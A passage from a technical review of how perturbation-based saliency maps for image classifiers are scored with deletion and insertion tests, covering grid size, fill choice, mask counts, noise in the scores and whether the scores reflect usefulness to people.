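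Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so the explanation must lie in which regions rank after the top few. Spread-out colours alone can't be the reason, because taking the square root of every HSIC value would spread the warm colours over more of the picture without changing either score.

As evidence, they varied the grid size for HSIC on MobileNetV2, a small classifier. Moving from a 6 by 6 grid to a 10 by 10 grid lowered the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340 and improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090. Sobol's low insertion score fits this trend, since Fel and colleagues used an 11 by 11 grid. But a fine grid should also have helped Sobol on deletion, where it did worse than HSIC.

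Two other results don't fit. When Novello and colleagues explained the object detector YOLOv4, HSIC scored worse than D-RISE on deletion (0.088 against 0.074) but better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634). In Sakowicz's tests, finer grids improved RISE's insertion score as well as its deletion score.

The starting image could explain the conflict over grid size. Sakowicz restored pixels to a blurred copy of the photograph. With a fine grid, the restored pieces are small and scattered. On a black canvas they would have sharp edges and resemble nothing in the training data, but on a blurred copy they merge with their surroundings. Scattered black holes would also make the score fall quickly in the deletion test, whether or not they covered the evidence. Sakowicz defined removal and restoration tests for both black and blurred fills, but compared grid sizes only with removal to black and restoration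 from blur. Running all four tests on the same maps would show whether the fill is responsible.

### Regions, smoothing and the number of masks

Published methods differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference produced a better score. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) split the methods into components and tested over 300 combinations of regions, masks, smoothing and formulas, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers.

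Their measure, symmetric relevance gain, combines the two tests. It removes pixels once from least to most important and once in the opposite order, then subtracts the second average score from the first. With the same fill in both directions, this is the insertion score minus the deletion score. According to earlier work they cite, the difference is less sensitive to the choice of fill than either score alone. For the ResNet50 results of Novello and colleagues, the difference is 0.440 for RISE, 0.376 for HSIC and 0.249 for Sobol, so RISE scores highest even though its maps settled most slowly.

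The choice of regions clearly affected the average gain. With RISE's formula, replacing a 7 by 7 grid with about 49 superpixels raised the gain from 15.9% to 18.0%. Blending the values smoothly across the grid's borders instead raised it to 17.6%, and combining superpixels with blending raised it to 18.8%. When the regions and smoothing were held fixed, the average gains from the formulas of RISE, LIME, SHAP and prediction difference analysis differed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

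The title leaves out the number of masks, which mattered more than any of these choices when the masks were random:

| Random masks per photograph | RISE | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 400 | 22.9% | 24.1% | 22.3% |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6% | 25.8% | 24.0% |

With 50 masks, the choice of formula matters because LIME and SHAP must fit about 50 unknowns to 50 scores, so the fit can reproduce nearly all the sampling noise. With 400 masks, this problem disappears and LIME has the highest gain.

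Pihlgren and Främling also tested masks with no randomness, which produce the same map on every run. Hiding one region at a time gave a gain of 13.3%, and showing one region at a time gave 14.9%. Fifty random masks with RISE's formula gave 16.0% for about the same number of queries, even though the map they produce changes considerably with the seed.

Orderly sets of masks still did worse than random ones when given more queries. One rule began with the masks that hide or show the fewest regions and worked towards those that hide half. With thousands of masks and RISE's formula, it reached only 17.8%, against 25.6% for random masks. For 49 regions and 4,000 masks, more than half of the masks this rule selects are identical in every run, because 2,452 masks hide or show at most two regions.

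Some of the advantage of random masks may come from the test. Symmetric relevance gain averages over images that range from fully visible to fully hidden, most of them far from either extreme. Random masks at $p=0.5$ also fall in this middle range, hiding about half of the photograph on average, whereas the orderly set consists of nearly full and nearly empty images. A measure based on small changes to the complete photograph might rank the two sets of masks differently.

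### Noise and ties in the scores

Benchmark scores for the same method vary between papers by more than many of the differences between methods they are used to measure. RISE's deletion score for a ResNet50 network on ImageNet was 0.1076 in the original paper, 0.127 in the Sobol paper and 0.114 in the HSIC paper. The network weights, photographs and fill were not all the same across these papers, so all three scores could be correct.

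Such differences can change which method scores better. Fel and colleagues reported in 2021 that Sobol beat RISE on deletion with both ResNet50 and VGG16. A year later, Novello and colleagues reported that RISE beat Sobol on deletion with both networks. Sobol's eight deletion and insertion scores are identical to three decimals in the two papers, although one used 2,000 photographs and the other 1,000. Novello and colleagues may have copied Sobol's scores from the earlier paper but run RISE again, in which case their comparison mixes two experiments.

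Good maps can also score little better than a random order on the deletion test. In Fel and colleagues' tests on EfficientNet, removing pixels at random gave a deletion score of 0.124, only slightly worse than RISE's 0.119 and Sobol's 0.104. Grad-CAM's deletion score of 0.130 was worse than random, although its insertion score was 0.393 against 0.115 for a random order. Scattered grey pixels apparently disrupt this network so much that the deletion test barely separates good maps from random ones.

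Occlusion had a deletion score of 0.350 on ResNet50V2, far worse than the 0.235 for random removal, and it was also worse than random on the other three networks. A sign error in the code may have reversed the ranking. Repeating the calculation would not reveal such an error, since occlusion gives the same map every time.

Even tiny changes to a map can alter its score. Sakowicz saved maps at half the usual numerical precision, which rounds each value to about three significant digits. The rounded maps looked identical to the originals, and their deletion and insertion scores changed by only 0.7% on average. But one score fell by 45% and another rose by 35%, presumably because rounding creates ties between pixels, which changes the order in which the test processes them.

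Scores for single photographs are noisy for the same reason. With the usual 49 cells, $p=0.5$ and 4,000 masks, Sakowicz's RISE maps had an SSIM of 0.9993 between runs, but the deletion score of one photograph had a standard deviation of about 0.0175, or 18% of the average score. If the scores of 50,000 photographs varied independently by this amount, the standard deviation of their average would be less than 0.0001. Petsiuk and colleagues reported deviations at least five times as large, which supports the earlier suspicion that their photographs shared masks or that the evaluation used fewer masks.

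The comparison also depends on how the scores are averaged. With 49 cells and $p=0.5$, VRISE had a slightly lower, and therefore better, average deletion score than RISE, 0.0955 against 0.0985. But when Sakowicz calculated the percentage change for each photograph and averaged those changes, VRISE was 11% worse on photographs with a single object. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as 100% in the second calculation but barely affects the first.

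### What a good score leaves open

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of a map's values, not on their size. In the three-region example, removing A, then B, then C gives a deletion score of 0.167, the best of the six possible orders. The exact occlusion, RISE, Banzhaf and Shapley maps all give this order, and so does a map with the arbitrary values 3, 2 and 1. We therefore can't use these scores to tell which target is right, or to detect a sampling error that doubles B's value but leaves it between those of A and C.

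The tests also mask the input, so they share the weaknesses of the maps they evaluate. If a classifier reacts strongly to black patches, a map made with black patches may predict its reaction in a black deletion test very well. The high score would be correct for that kind of damage, but it would not show what the model relies on in an intact photograph. Brunke and colleagues' flamingo example shows that a different fill can reverse the ranking of two finished maps.

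Testing on a model whose correct map is known avoids some of these problems. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if a watermark filling one cell of a 7 by 7 grid is visible, and 0 otherwise. A faithful map highlights only that cell. But this is an easy case for random masking, because about 75 hard-edged masks are enough for the marked cell to lead any given other cell by five standard deviations. In the earlier photograph with 25 equally useful cells, the original RISE formula needed 32,500 masks. A method that passes a watermark test with a few hundred masks may therefore still produce noisy maps when the evidence is spread over the image.

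In 2024, Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared explanation methods on image datasets built so that the correct explanation is known. Methods that pass information backwards through the network were more accurate than masking methods, although their maps tended to look noisier. That noise is mostly speckle that reappears each time a gradient map is computed, so the result is about how clean a map looks, not how much it changes with the random seed.

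None of these tests measures whether a map helps people. Pihlgren and Främling write that it is unknown whether maps that score high on their measure are more useful to people, and they doubt that such scores can fairly compare different kinds of maps, such as those showing large patches and those showing fine outlines. In 2021, Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen found that automatic scores for saliency maps correlated poorly with how accurately people classified images with the help of a model and its maps.

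An experiment could isolate the effect of sampling noise by giving one group of people maps made from 500 masks and another group maps made from 50,000, with the same model, photographs and settings. The model would be built so that the researchers know which parts of each picture it uses, and both groups would try to identify those parts. The model would have to use many regions, because if it relied on a single watermark, both groups would see nearly the same map.
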